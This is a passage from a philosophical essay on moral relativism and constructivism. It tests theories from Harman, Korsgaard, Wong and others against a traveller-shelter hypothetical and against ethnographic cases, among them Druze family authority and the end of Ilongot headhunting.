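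This protects the traveller, but oddly, the protection depends on what the coastal people have to gain or fear from outsiders. If they lived on a remote island and had no such interests, a shipwrecked sailor might have no claim on them, although he would need their help just as badly. Copp's theory is better at explaining why recognising a duty to strangers is useful to the coastal people than at explaining why the traveller's life matters.

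Copp's theory is easier to test than most, because it depends on what helps societies. Researchers could compare ports that recognise a duty of emergency shelter with similar ports that don't. If both kinds fared the same, more than one moral code would meet a society's needs equally well, and Copp's position would be much closer to Wong's.

### Street and Korsgaard on the individual

Street, who set out the evolutionary dilemma for realists, builds values from the standpoint of the individual instead of the group. On her view, the claim that someone has a reason to do something is true if it follows from that person's values and the non-moral facts. People can be wrong about what their own values commit them to. Suppose the grandmother in the coast family can't bear to let any creature suffer, but has never thought to apply this to travellers. She still had a reason to open the door. Her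 son-in-law, who cares only about his savings, may have had none. If so, there is no single answer for the household or for the coast as a whole.

Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued only torturing people would have most reason to torture them. Many people will think this shows that her theory is false. She can reply that real people are hardly ever like that, because evolution and upbringing have given nearly everyone some concern for others.

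Some evidence suggests that individuals are a better place to start than cultures. In the 42-nation experiment, how far people favoured compatriots varied much more within countries than between them. But it is hard to see how fieldwork could refute Street. If everyone turned out to care about strangers, she could say that everyone has a reason to help them, and that each person's reason comes from their own values.

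Christine Korsgaard also starts from the individual, but concludes that everyone has duties to everyone else. The argument of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons for what they do.
2. They find reasons in how they think of themselves, for instance as a mother, an innkeeper or a hill villager.
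3. They could give up any one of these identities, but they need some identity of this kind because they are human beings who reflect.
4. So anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose and act for reasons.
5. Reasons are public. If my humanity gives you a reason to consider me, yours gives me a reason to consider you.
6. So everyone must value the humanity of everyone else.

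If this argument works, the family wronged the traveller whatever people on the coast think. Street rejects it because she doesn't believe any particular values follow just from being someone who values things. Other critics accept step 4 but not step 5, since a man can depend on his own ability to choose without caring about a stranger's.

Korsgaard replies that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. When the traveller calls through the door, the family can't hear her as mere noise, because they understand that she is giving them a reason. But people can understand a plea without accepting it. The Hurons knew that their captive could suffer, and they still burned him. Korsgaard can consistently say that they were committed to valuing his humanity and failed to do so, but then what people actually do can hardly count against her argument. Fieldwork could challenge step 2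 by describing people who deliberate without thinking of themselves in any of these ways, though such people are hard to imagine.

| Philosopher | Did the family wrong the traveller? | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harman | Not if they reject the duty even after thinking it through | Their accepting an agreement that covers strangers |
| Velleman | Not unless the coast's own way of life gives them a reason to help her | A change in that way of life |
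| Wong | Yes by the hill code and no by the coast code, if both are adequate | Evidence that one of the codes fails to support cooperation |
| Copp | Probably | The coast's having nothing to gain from visitors |
| Street | It depends on what each member of the family values | A change in those values |
| Korsgaard | Yes | Only a flaw in her argument |

### Do the two communities still disagree?

A hill woman says that the family did wrong, and a coast woman says that they didn't. If the hill woman means "wrong by hill standards" and the coast woman means "not wrong by coast standards", both can be right, but they aren't contradicting each other. This reading seems mistaken, because the women think they disagree. The philosopher Charles Stevenson raised this objection to relativism.

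Harman replies that when a relativist simply calls an act wrong, she assumes that her listeners, and the person who did it, share the relevant part of her morality. Two relativists who argue about an act therefore do mean to disagree. If they discover that they accept different moralities, they have to stop calling acts simply wrong. The problem with this reply is that the hill woman would have to stop calling the family's conduct wrong just when she learns that they see nothing wrong with it, which is when most people would most want to call it wrong.

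Most people aren't relativists, and Harman treats their judgements differently. He compares them to measurements of mass by a physicist who has never heard of Einstein. Someone who knows that mass depends on a frame of reference can still count such a measurement as right if it is right relative to the physicist's frame. Harman likewise counts a non-relativist's moral judgement as right if it is right relative to the morality she accepts. The hill woman and the coast woman then contradict each other, and both are right in this special sense. But neither means her judgement in that sense, since each thinks the other is mistaken about the family and not just using different standards. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman also mentions a "projectivist" way of speaking, in which people assess each other's moral claims relative to their own framework. This would let the two women go on arguing,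 but it wouldn't give them a common standard for settling the argument.

Other relativists try to keep the contradiction by changing the theory of truth. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, "the family did wrong" means the same thing in both communities, but whether it is true can vary with the context. The two women can then disagree without either being mistaken. Velleman thinks this is impossible and would rather give up the disagreement. He compares the two communities to pedestrians walking in opposite directions, where "straight ahead" can be correct for one and "straight back" for the other.

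The comparison with pedestrians works only as long as each can follow his own directions, whereas the family can't both open the door and keep it shut. Velleman accepts that communities can have practical disagreements about how to treat someone, but denies that any single claim is at issue between them. He therefore has to explain why people arguing about what to do give each other reasons, as if one side might be right. Kauppinen notes how odd it would be to say, "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture". The second half seems to contradict the first, which it wouldn't do if "wrong" just meant "wrong for us".

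Carol Rovane proposes that people with different moralities may live in separate moral worlds, where they can neither disagree with one another nor accept both moralities. She says this implies that people in different worlds might be unable to learn from or teach one another. Anthropological evidence counts against any general claim that they cannot. Captives have become relatives, the Urapmin learned a new morality while keeping much of the old one, and ethnographers regularly come to understand what their hosts blame people for.

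Relativists have also appealed to a rule of interpretation like Davidson's, that we should assume people are right about most things. By this rule, we might conclude that the hill people and the coast people are talking about different things and are both right. Dogramaci (2021), defending moral realism, criticises arguments of this kind by Harman and Street. An argument that starts from moral disagreement is suspect if it concludes that there was none.

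This objection does not affect all constructivists. If Korsgaard is right, the two women disagree in the ordinary way and the woman from the coast is mistaken. On Copp's theory, they can at least disagree about what the coastal society needs.

### People who belong to several groups

Now suppose the woman behind the coast door grew up in the hills and married into the family. Her parents taught her never to turn anyone away, but her husband's relatives expect her to follow their customs. If duties depend on a group's practice, it isn't clear which group's practice determines hers.

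Harman accepts that people typically belong to more than one morality. His example is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play has a duty to bury her brother although the king has forbidden it. Harman says that when someone accepts two conflicting moralities, a judgement based on either can be true. The wife ought to open the door, relative to what she accepted as a child, and ought to leave it shut, relative to what she accepted when she married. This describes her problem accurately, but she still has to do one or the other. She could ask which act she has the best reasons for, given all her intentions. But then the standard that matters is her own rather than any group's, which brings Harman close to Street.

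Harman allows for this in the case of a single person. A pacifist may think it would be wrong for him to kill without thinking it wrong for soldiers to do so. Harman describes this as a morality with one member. If such moralities are possible, cultures have no special status and are only groups in which many people happen to have similar intentions.

Velleman writes as though everyone belonged to exactly one well-defined community. He admits that this is false but calls it a useful idealisation. An idealisation is useful only where the details it ignores make little difference, as when physicists ignore friction, and mixed membership often matters a great deal in questions about outsiders. The theory leaves out the people whose duties are hardest to settle, such as adopted captives, people who marry into another village and merchants in a mixed port.

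Copp can say that the hills and the coast may belong to a larger society with its own needs. If people from the two places trade with and marry each other, that society may have most reason to adopt a common rule about shelter. This is plausible, but Copp would then have to explain when a group of people counts as a society. The woman may also still get conflicting answers from the larger society and the smaller one.

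Korsgaard expects people to have several identities, and she puts humanity first because the others depend on it. So the wife must not leave anyone to die, whichever family she belongs to. This settles her problem at the door, but not every such conflict. If she has one spare bed and has to choose between a hill cousin and her husband's uncle, she must respect both as human beings, but that doesn't determine which of them should get the bed.

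### Why keep the bargain?

Even if a duty began as an agreement, it isn't obvious why anyone has to keep the agreement. Saying that people also agreed to keep their agreements doesn't help, because the same question arises about that agreement.

Harman thinks this objection mistakes agreement for a ceremony. In his sense, to agree is to intend to do your part if others do theirs, and someone who intends to do something already has a motive to do it. He gives a similar answer to the worry that an agreement kept in place by fear can't create real duties. He says the rule that forced promises don't bind is itself part of what people have agreed.

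This explains why people who accept an agreement tend to keep it, but duties matter most when people would rather not do them. Suppose a hill farmer is warm in bed when someone knocks, and he decides to stop taking people in. If he has really given up that intention, he seems to have left the agreement rather than broken it. Harman can say the farmer is still bound if he hasn't thought it through. But if he has thought it through and doesn't care, the agreement no longer gives him a duty. Nor does it give one to someone who only pretended to agree. Harman says such a person may or may not have a reason to be honest.

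He accepts this because he thinks that moral demands, unlike legal ones, always give the people they apply to a compelling reason to act. A law can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it. Many philosophers reply that morality is like the law here, and that a man can have a duty to help a freezing stranger even if nothing motivates him to.

Velleman bases the authority of custom on the need to be understood. A person who constantly acts in ways that nobody can interpret will soon have no one to deal with. But the neighbours of the farmer who stays in bed will understand him perfectly and still think him mean. Kauppinen adds that showing something to be ordinary doesn't justify it. If the police ordinarily arrest black people brutally, the fact that this is ordinary is itself the problem. Velleman can answer that people who object to the brutality are relying on other attitudes that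 are also ordinary in their community. But Kauppinen thinks that we often mean to give reasons that any reasonable person should accept, whatever is ordinary where they live.

Some philosophers appeal to an agreement people would make rather than one they have made. In *Rationality in Agreement*, Harman (2009) contrasts his view with that of John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose in a fair starting position. A hypothetical agreement can include the traveller, since someone who didn't know which side of the door she would be on would probably want it open. But nobody has promised to keep a hypothetical agreement, so its authority must come from something else, presumably the fairness of the conditions under which people would make it.

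*Resource Rational Contractualism*, an article on moral psychology, proposes that much of people's moral thinking consists of shortcuts for working out what they would agree to if they could bargain. If so, people may often think as though they had made an agreement when they haven't. That would help explain why contracts seem a natural model for morality, but not why anyone must do what the imagined bargainers would choose.

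T. M. Scanlon has long argued that morality is about being able to justify our actions to others. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now regrets having named this theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on some actual or hypothetical agreement. On this theory, the family must be able to justify the shut door to the woman outside even if they never agreed to anything, and "we don't do that here" is unlikely to satisfy her. Her claim to a justification doesn't depend on the customs of the coast, so a cultural constructivist can't use it to explain the authority of custom.

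Korsgaard has the most ambitious answer. She thinks that a person who betrays the identity that gives her reasons is in some sense no longer herself, and that nobody can give up their humanity and still act for reasons. Enoch objected in 2006 that someone could ask why they should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense, rather than something very similar without these commitments. Her defenders reply that nobody can ask for reasons without already being an agent. That may be so, but people can be unable to avoid an activity without having a reason to do it well, as when guards force a prisoner to play chess and he doesn't care whether he wins.

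## Can a constructed morality be criticised or improved?

Suppose the traveller dies on the coast that night. A sailmaker tells her neighbours that the family did wrong and that everyone in the harbour owes strangers shelter. Hardly anyone agrees with her. If the coast people have only the duties their own practice recognises, and it recognises none to strangers, she is mistaken, like someone who insists that seashells are money in a town where no shop will take them.

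Winning the argument would help her less than she might hope. The difficulty affects every reformer:

1. What people in a society ought to do depends on that society's practice.
2. A reformer says that something the practice allows is wrong.
3. So she is mistaken for as long as she needs to argue.
4. If she persuades everyone, the practice changes and her claim becomes true. The change then looks good by the new standards. But if the hill people stopped sheltering strangers, that change would look just as good by theirs.

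The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates step 4 with American slavery. If slavery was permissible by the standards Americans accepted before the Civil War and impermissible by those they accepted afterwards, a relativist can apparently say that morals changed but not that they improved.

Most constructivists reply that a society's morality is more than what most of its members currently approve of. They disagree about what else a reformer can appeal to.

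### What a reformer can appeal to

A reformer might appeal to values that her society already holds. The fundamental standards of a moral code may have implications that few people have noticed, much as a constitution may forbid a law that everyone has obeyed for years. On this view, opponents of slavery were right even when few people agreed with them, because slavery conflicted with values that Americans already professed.

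But people can disagree about what those values imply. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used the principles of the Declaration of Independence to argue against slavery. Five years later Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote, in the *Dred Scott* case, that the founders had not meant the Declaration's phrase "all men" to include black people. Otherwise, he argued, their conduct would have flagrantly contradicted their principles, since many of them owned slaves. Taney was using the founders' practice to interpret their words, as a constructivist might be expected to do. It is hard to say he was wrong without giving the words more authority than the practice, and a constructivist needs a reason to do that.

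A reformer can also ask what morality is for. On Wong's theory, for example, a code that leaves half the population unable to pursue their own purposes effectively is inadequate even if nearly everyone accepts it, so a lone critic can be right. The sailmaker, however, would have to show that the coast code fails the coast people, and the traveller was not one of them.

Finally, a reformer can speak for those who had no say in the agreement. An agreement that a powerful few imposed on the rest has no better claim to authority than one kept in place by fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the alternative that authority belongs to the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of a society would accept. A critic can fairly ask why only members count, when the traveller had more at stake than anyone.

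This reply helps outsiders most, but it creates a problem for cultural constructivists. If the requirement to consult everyone comes from a society's own practice, it doesn't bind societies that leave out slaves and strangers. If it binds them anyway, at least one moral standard doesn't depend on practice. Kant and Scanlon would accept that conclusion, but a cultural constructivist can't accept it without changing the theory.

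### Who speaks for a culture?

*Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts* (Wainryb and Turiel, 1994) examines how people judge authority within families. In the first study, 88 Druze and Jewish men and adolescent boys considered stories in which a husband or father objected to what his wife, daughter or son was doing, or the wife or child objected to what he was doing. The Druze are a religious minority whose community in Israel gives husbands and fathers a great deal of power. The Druze participants gave men more power over wives and daughters than the Jewish participants did, but both groups often talked about what individuals were entitled to do.

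Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, explains that Druze participants thought the wife or daughter should give way in both kinds of story, but for different reasons. When a man objected to his wife's choice, they talked about duties and family roles. When she objected to his, they talked about his freedom to decide for himself. The Druze value both duty and personal freedom, but men get most of the freedom, so it would be misleading to say that the Druze value duty more.

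The participants in the second study were Druze girls and women, in three age groups averaging about 13, 17 and 38. They accepted that men's power was legitimate, but most said that the men's demands were unfair and violated the rights of wives and daughters. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a footballer can accept a referee's authority and still think a decision is unfair. The girls and women also said that if a wife disobeyed, her husband might divorce her, throw her out or hurt her.

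Fear of such consequences may only postpone disobedience. Wainryb cites a study by Mattison Mines of Indian men and women who had private goals that their families opposed. Many put these goals off until later in life, when their relatives could no longer threaten to disinherit them.

Because Druze women complain that men's authority over them is unfair, a constructivist can treat a wife who objects as a critic from within Druze society. But Druze practice then includes both the authority and the judgement against it, and the constructivist still has to say which of them determines what a wife ought to do.

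In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that governments usually negotiate a minority's special cultural rights with the group's leaders, who are mostly men. The rights may then strengthen these men's control over women at home, where outsiders seldom look. Uma Narayan, a philosopher who grew up in India, argued that leaders are selective about what they call tradition. They may accept new clothes, machines and forms of government, but describe a change in the position of women as a betrayal of the culture. She also criticised Western feminists who take such leaders at their word and treat widow-burning, for example, as typical of India, when most Indian communities never practised it.

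The evidence is against the general claim that talk of rights is a Western import, a reply that defenders of a culture sometimes give to critics. Wainryb reports that Druze children and adolescents regard freedom of speech and religion as rights that people have whatever the law says. In *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, Wainryb and Recchia cite a review of many studies, which found that supposedly individualistic and collectivistic societies do not differ greatly or systematically. This finding also weakens the contrast between community and autonomy that Wong uses to argue for more than one true morality.

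Usha Menon and Richard Shweder, however, warn against treating every complaint by a woman as rebellion. They studied Hindu women in the temple town of Bhubaneswar, who grumbled, dragged their feet and withheld advice when they felt unappreciated. Menon and Shweder concluded that the women were upholding a moral order that prized duty, modesty and self-discipline, and were merely annoyed with their families. Wainryb objects that they don't say what would count as real opposition. She adds that women elsewhere have risked beatings and the loss of their children to escape arrangements they thought unjust.

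Both descriptions could be true, of different women. Women who don't complain at all are harder to interpret. Wainryb thinks we should be sceptical of consent from people who have never had much choice, and gives the extreme example of slaves in Mauritania who could hardly imagine a society without slavery. That seems reasonable, but if we count complaints as proof of injustice and silence as proof of worse injustice, the evidence becomes one-sided. One way to avoid this is to see what people do when they get more choice.

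The Druze offer a partial test. Halabi, in *The Faith, the Honor of Women, the Land*, argues that Druze women in Israel accept a sexual double standard as a "patriarchal deal" that gives them access to higher education. Abu Reesh (2026) similarly finds that they have made large gains in education and work while expectations about honour and marriage persist. If Halabi is right, these women accept the rule in exchange for something they want, which is neither simple endorsement nor rejection, and those who can get an education without accepting the rule may well stop accepting it.

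### The end of Ilongot headhunting

Druze wives belong to the society whose rules they criticise. People whom a society treats as outsiders usually can't take part in its arguments, so a case where a people stopped killing outsiders deserves a close look.

The Ilongot, who call themselves Bugkalot, live in the mountains about 90 miles north-east of Manila. Renato and Michelle Rosaldo spent thirty months with them between 1967 and 1974, when the Ilongot numbered about 3,500. A headhunting party would walk for days or weeks, going hungry on the way, then set an ambush and kill the first person who came along. The men cut off the victim's head and threw it away. Young men longed to take a head because it entitled them to wear red hornbill earrings. The older men who led them already had the earrings. They said grief filled them with rage, and that throwing away a head let them throw away the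 rage.

Renato Rosaldo (1989), in *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, admits that for years he thought this explanation too simple. He once suggested to a man named Insan that one death might cancel out another. Insan replied that somebody could think so, but the Ilongot did not. Rosaldo began to take the explanation literally only after Michelle Rosaldo fell to her death in 1981 and he felt a similar rage. His experience makes the men's account easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why most grieving people never want to behead anyone. Ilongot men had also learned that a beheading would bring relief.

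In 1972 President Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law, and rumours reached the hills that the government would execute headhunters by firing squad. The men agreed to stop. Headhunting had already changed a great deal over the previous century, as Rosaldo (1980) shows in *Ilongot Headhunting, 1883-1974*. When raiding had become impossible before, the men had stopped and let their anger fade as best they could. By 1974 they had another option, which was to convert to evangelical Christianity.

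That year a man lost a baby, the seventh of his children to die, and soon afterwards became a Christian. Rosaldo assumed that the man hoped the new religion would protect the rest of his family. An Ilongot friend told Rosaldo sharply that he had missed the point. The man could no longer go headhunting, and without another way of coping, his grief would have been unbearable. As a Christian he could believe that the dead had gone to a better world.

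Others felt the loss of headhunting itself. Some friends asked the Rosaldos to play a recording of a headhunting celebration from five years earlier, then abruptly told them to turn it off. One of them, Tukbaw, explained that it hurt to hear the song when there would never be another celebration. He said it would be better if he had accepted God, but he was still "an Ilongot at heart" and ached when he looked at young men whom he would never lead to take a head.

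Tukbaw sounds more like someone who had lost an important part of his life because of a threat than someone who had come to think that headhunting was wrong. If all the Ilongot had been like him, coercion would explain why they stopped, and their values would have outlasted the practice.

But later researchers give a more complicated history. Yang (2015), in *State Recognition or State Appropriation?*, reports that by the time settlers arrived in the 1970s, most people in the settlement she studied had converted and headhunting was in serious decline. Missionaries had by then worked there for more than a decade. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Facehunting*, dates the decline to the 1960s, when evangelism was spreading, although one of the men he knew took part in a killing as late as 1993. Mikkelsen and Søgaard, in *Violent potentials*, state that more than half of adult men took part in such killings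 until the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with a general halt in 1972.

The change probably happened differently in different places. Where Yang worked, conversion seems to have brought about much of it before martial law. Among the Rosaldos' friends, fear ruled out headhunting as a way of dealing with grief and so made conversion more attractive. They were both coerced and persuaded, but the persuasion was mostly about the mourner's pain. A man could convert for the reason Rosaldo's friend gave without ever deciding that the people in the valley had a moral claim on him.

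Mikkelsen suggests that the Ilongot may have recognised such a claim all along. A man of about 60 told him he had once needed both hands to hold his knife, and not only because he was afraid. He said that killing a person was hard and was supposed to be hard. Mikkelsen argues that headhunting changed a man because it broke a bond he felt with his victim, and he rejects the Rosaldos' picture of a practice everyone simply accepted. If Mikkelsen is right, a reformer could have appealed to something the killers already felt. But they spoke in 2010, after decades of Christianity and schooling, and the man may have understood his memories differently by then.

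The Ilongot still distrusted outsiders after they gave up killing. Yang says headhunting had helped keep them independent of the state. Large numbers of settlers then moved in and took land, and people in the settlement she studied feared the newcomers would poison their water. Some settlers married into Ilongot families and received land as relatives, but a Bugkalot official told Yang that others should go back where they came from.

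### Three accounts of moral progress

Most people would call the end of headhunting an improvement, and the people in the valleys had an obvious reason to agree. Several philosophers have tried to explain why such a change is progress without saying that people discovered a moral fact that exists independently of them.

Richard Rorty thought that moral progress means coming to see more kinds of people as "one of us". In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argued that novels and journalism do more for this than philosophical arguments, because they let readers imagine a stranger's pain and humiliation. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, for instance, got many white readers to feel for a slave mother separated from her child. Rorty accepted that his preference for a wider "we" came from his own liberal culture, and that he had no neutral way to prove it right to everyone else.

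Rorty's account plausibly describes how sympathy often spreads, though it doesn't fit what Rosaldo heard from the Ilongot, who talked about their own grief. A more serious problem is that stories can also make the group smaller. The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* presented black men as a danger to white women and helped revive the Ku Klux Klan. Rorty could say that he deplored the film and admired the novel, but he could not say that the people the film won over were mistaken by any standard beyond those of people like himself.

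Philip Kitcher gives reformers more grounds for criticism. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as something like a technology, which people invented tens of thousands of years ago because their limited concern for one another kept causing trouble in small groups. They make progress when they solve such problems better, just as doctors make progress without heading towards perfect health. In later work he describes an ideal conversation in which everyone affected by a practice takes part, knows the facts and tries to understand the others. He considers a practice defective if the people in such a conversation could not agree to keep it.

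On this account, it was progress when the bereaved father found a way to live with his grief that didn't require a stranger's death. But this counts the stranger's death as a problem, so Kitcher, like Wong and Copp, has to explain why outsiders' troubles matter. He can reply that groups that deal with one another face the same kind of trouble on a larger scale. Like Copp's theory, though, this reply gives groups little reason to care about outsiders who can't cause them trouble.

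In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people evolved to be more or less inclusive depending on their surroundings, rather than permanently tribal. Where they face raids, epidemics or fierce competition for resources, they tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. They can extend concern to foreigners, and even to animals, when life is safe and prosperous. If so, concern for outsiders can shrink again, and politicians can cause this by persuading people that foreigners carry disease or mean them harm.

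Cashdan's finding that hostility to outsiders was associated with frequent war fits this theory. The Ilongot case also fits, but only if we distinguish how people act from whom they care about. In the 1970s the Ilongot had soldiers to fear and settlers were taking their land, so Buchanan and Powell would expect them to remain suspicious, as many did. The threat of punishment and a religion that forbade killing could still reduce it.

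Reformers can use the theory to decide what to work on. The sailmaker might achieve more by getting more beds built than by making speeches, because people who can easily spare a bed have less reason to resist a duty to offer one. But explaining why concern grows does not show that it should. Buchanan and Powell assume that ending slavery was progress and ask how it came about, leaving open the question of what makes it progress.

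### Borrowing other people's ideas

In practice, a reformer can borrow values from another society rather than relying on her own society's values or on a standard independent of every society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people sometimes come to think another society's values are better than their own, which is hard to explain if each society is the only authority over its members.

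The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied this kind of borrowing in *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006). She found that local activists act as translators. They present ideas from United Nations treaties in terms people at home recognise, and they turn people's complaints into claims that officials and lawyers can use.

In rural Hong Kong, for example, the British colonial government had preserved customary rules that kept daughters from inheriting land. Some women whose fathers had died without sons complained that male relatives had cheated them. At first they spoke mostly of how badly their families had treated them. Activists and legislators helped them describe the same events as discrimination, and in 1994 the legislature changed the law. The women had a grievance before anyone talked to them about human rights, but describing it in those terms helped them gain allies and a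 remedy.

Merry describes a case where translation went wrong. A UN committee criticised *bulubulu*, a Fijian ceremony of apology, because families used it to have rape charges dropped. Many Fijians valued the ceremony for settling all kinds of quarrels, and took the criticism as an attack on their way of life. A narrower complaint about its use in rape cases would have had more local support. But Merry also saw the opposite danger, that activists who adapt an idea too closely to local values may leave out whatever challenged those values.

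Her work suggests that Herskovits was right in 1947 to worry about how a list of rights would sound outside the West, but that he underestimated what people could do with it. It also makes the first reply to the reformer's problem more useful, because the members of a society keep adding to the values it already holds. Still, a society can borrow bad ideas as easily as good ones. European racial theories also travelled widely, and many people translated them into local terms.

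### Does relativism require tolerance?

Many people are drawn to relativism because it seems to tell powerful countries to leave others alone. Bernard Williams attacked this idea in 1972. The popular version, as he described it, makes three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society depends on what works for that society.
3. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

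The conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense meant to apply to every society, which the first claim rules out. If the hill people's code required them to raid the coast until the people there took in travellers, raiding would be right for them. A relativist who opposes the raid has to rely on some particular morality.

Williams's objection shows that relativism doesn't entail tolerance, but a relativist can still have other reasons to be tolerant. Wong gave one in his 1984 book *Moral Relativity*. Under his justification principle, we should not interfere with other people's aims unless we could justify the interference to them if they were fully rational and informed. Suppose the coast code is one of several adequate moralities. The coast people could then know all the facts, reason perfectly and still reject the hill people's case for interfering. Relativism therefore supports tolerance when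 combined with this principle, because it implies that such justifications will sometimes be unavailable.

Wong's principle is itself a moral premise, so it doesn't bind people whose morality doesn't include it. Wong also allows that other values can outweigh it, for instance when a practice does serious harm. It also matters a great deal whose agreement we ask for. A government that stopped headhunting might not have been able to justify this to Tukbaw, but Tukbaw could hardly have justified headhunting to a victim. Anyone who accepts the principle has to apply it to the headhunter as well as the government, and then it supports protecting the victim.

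The same question comes up in disputes about female genital cutting. Shweder has compared it to cosmetic surgery in the West and argued that Western critics are mostly expressing disgust. Wainryb answers that adults choose breast implants, even if under social pressure, while relatives have girls as young as four or five cut by force. If tolerance means not overriding people's aims without a justification they could accept, a girl who resists being cut has a claim to tolerance too.

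Williams himself defended a more limited relativism. He distinguished ways of life that people could really adopt from those they only know about, such as the life of a medieval samurai, and thought that judging the second kind as right or wrong often has little point. This seems sensible for the distant past but is less helpful when a society's practices harm outsiders. A farmer in the valley below the Ilongot might have had no prospect of living as they did, but he would still have had good reason to object to being killed by headhunters.

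Methodological relativism doesn't require tolerance either. Rosaldo writes in *Of Headhunters and Soldiers* that "to understand is not to forgive." While he was living with the Ilongot in the late 1960s, the American army called him up for the war in Vietnam. He half expected his hosts to be impressed that he might get to kill people, but they were horrified. In 1945 they had seen an officer order his men into the line of fire, and they could not understand how anyone could tell his brothers to give up their lives. They offered to hide Rosaldo where the army would never find him.
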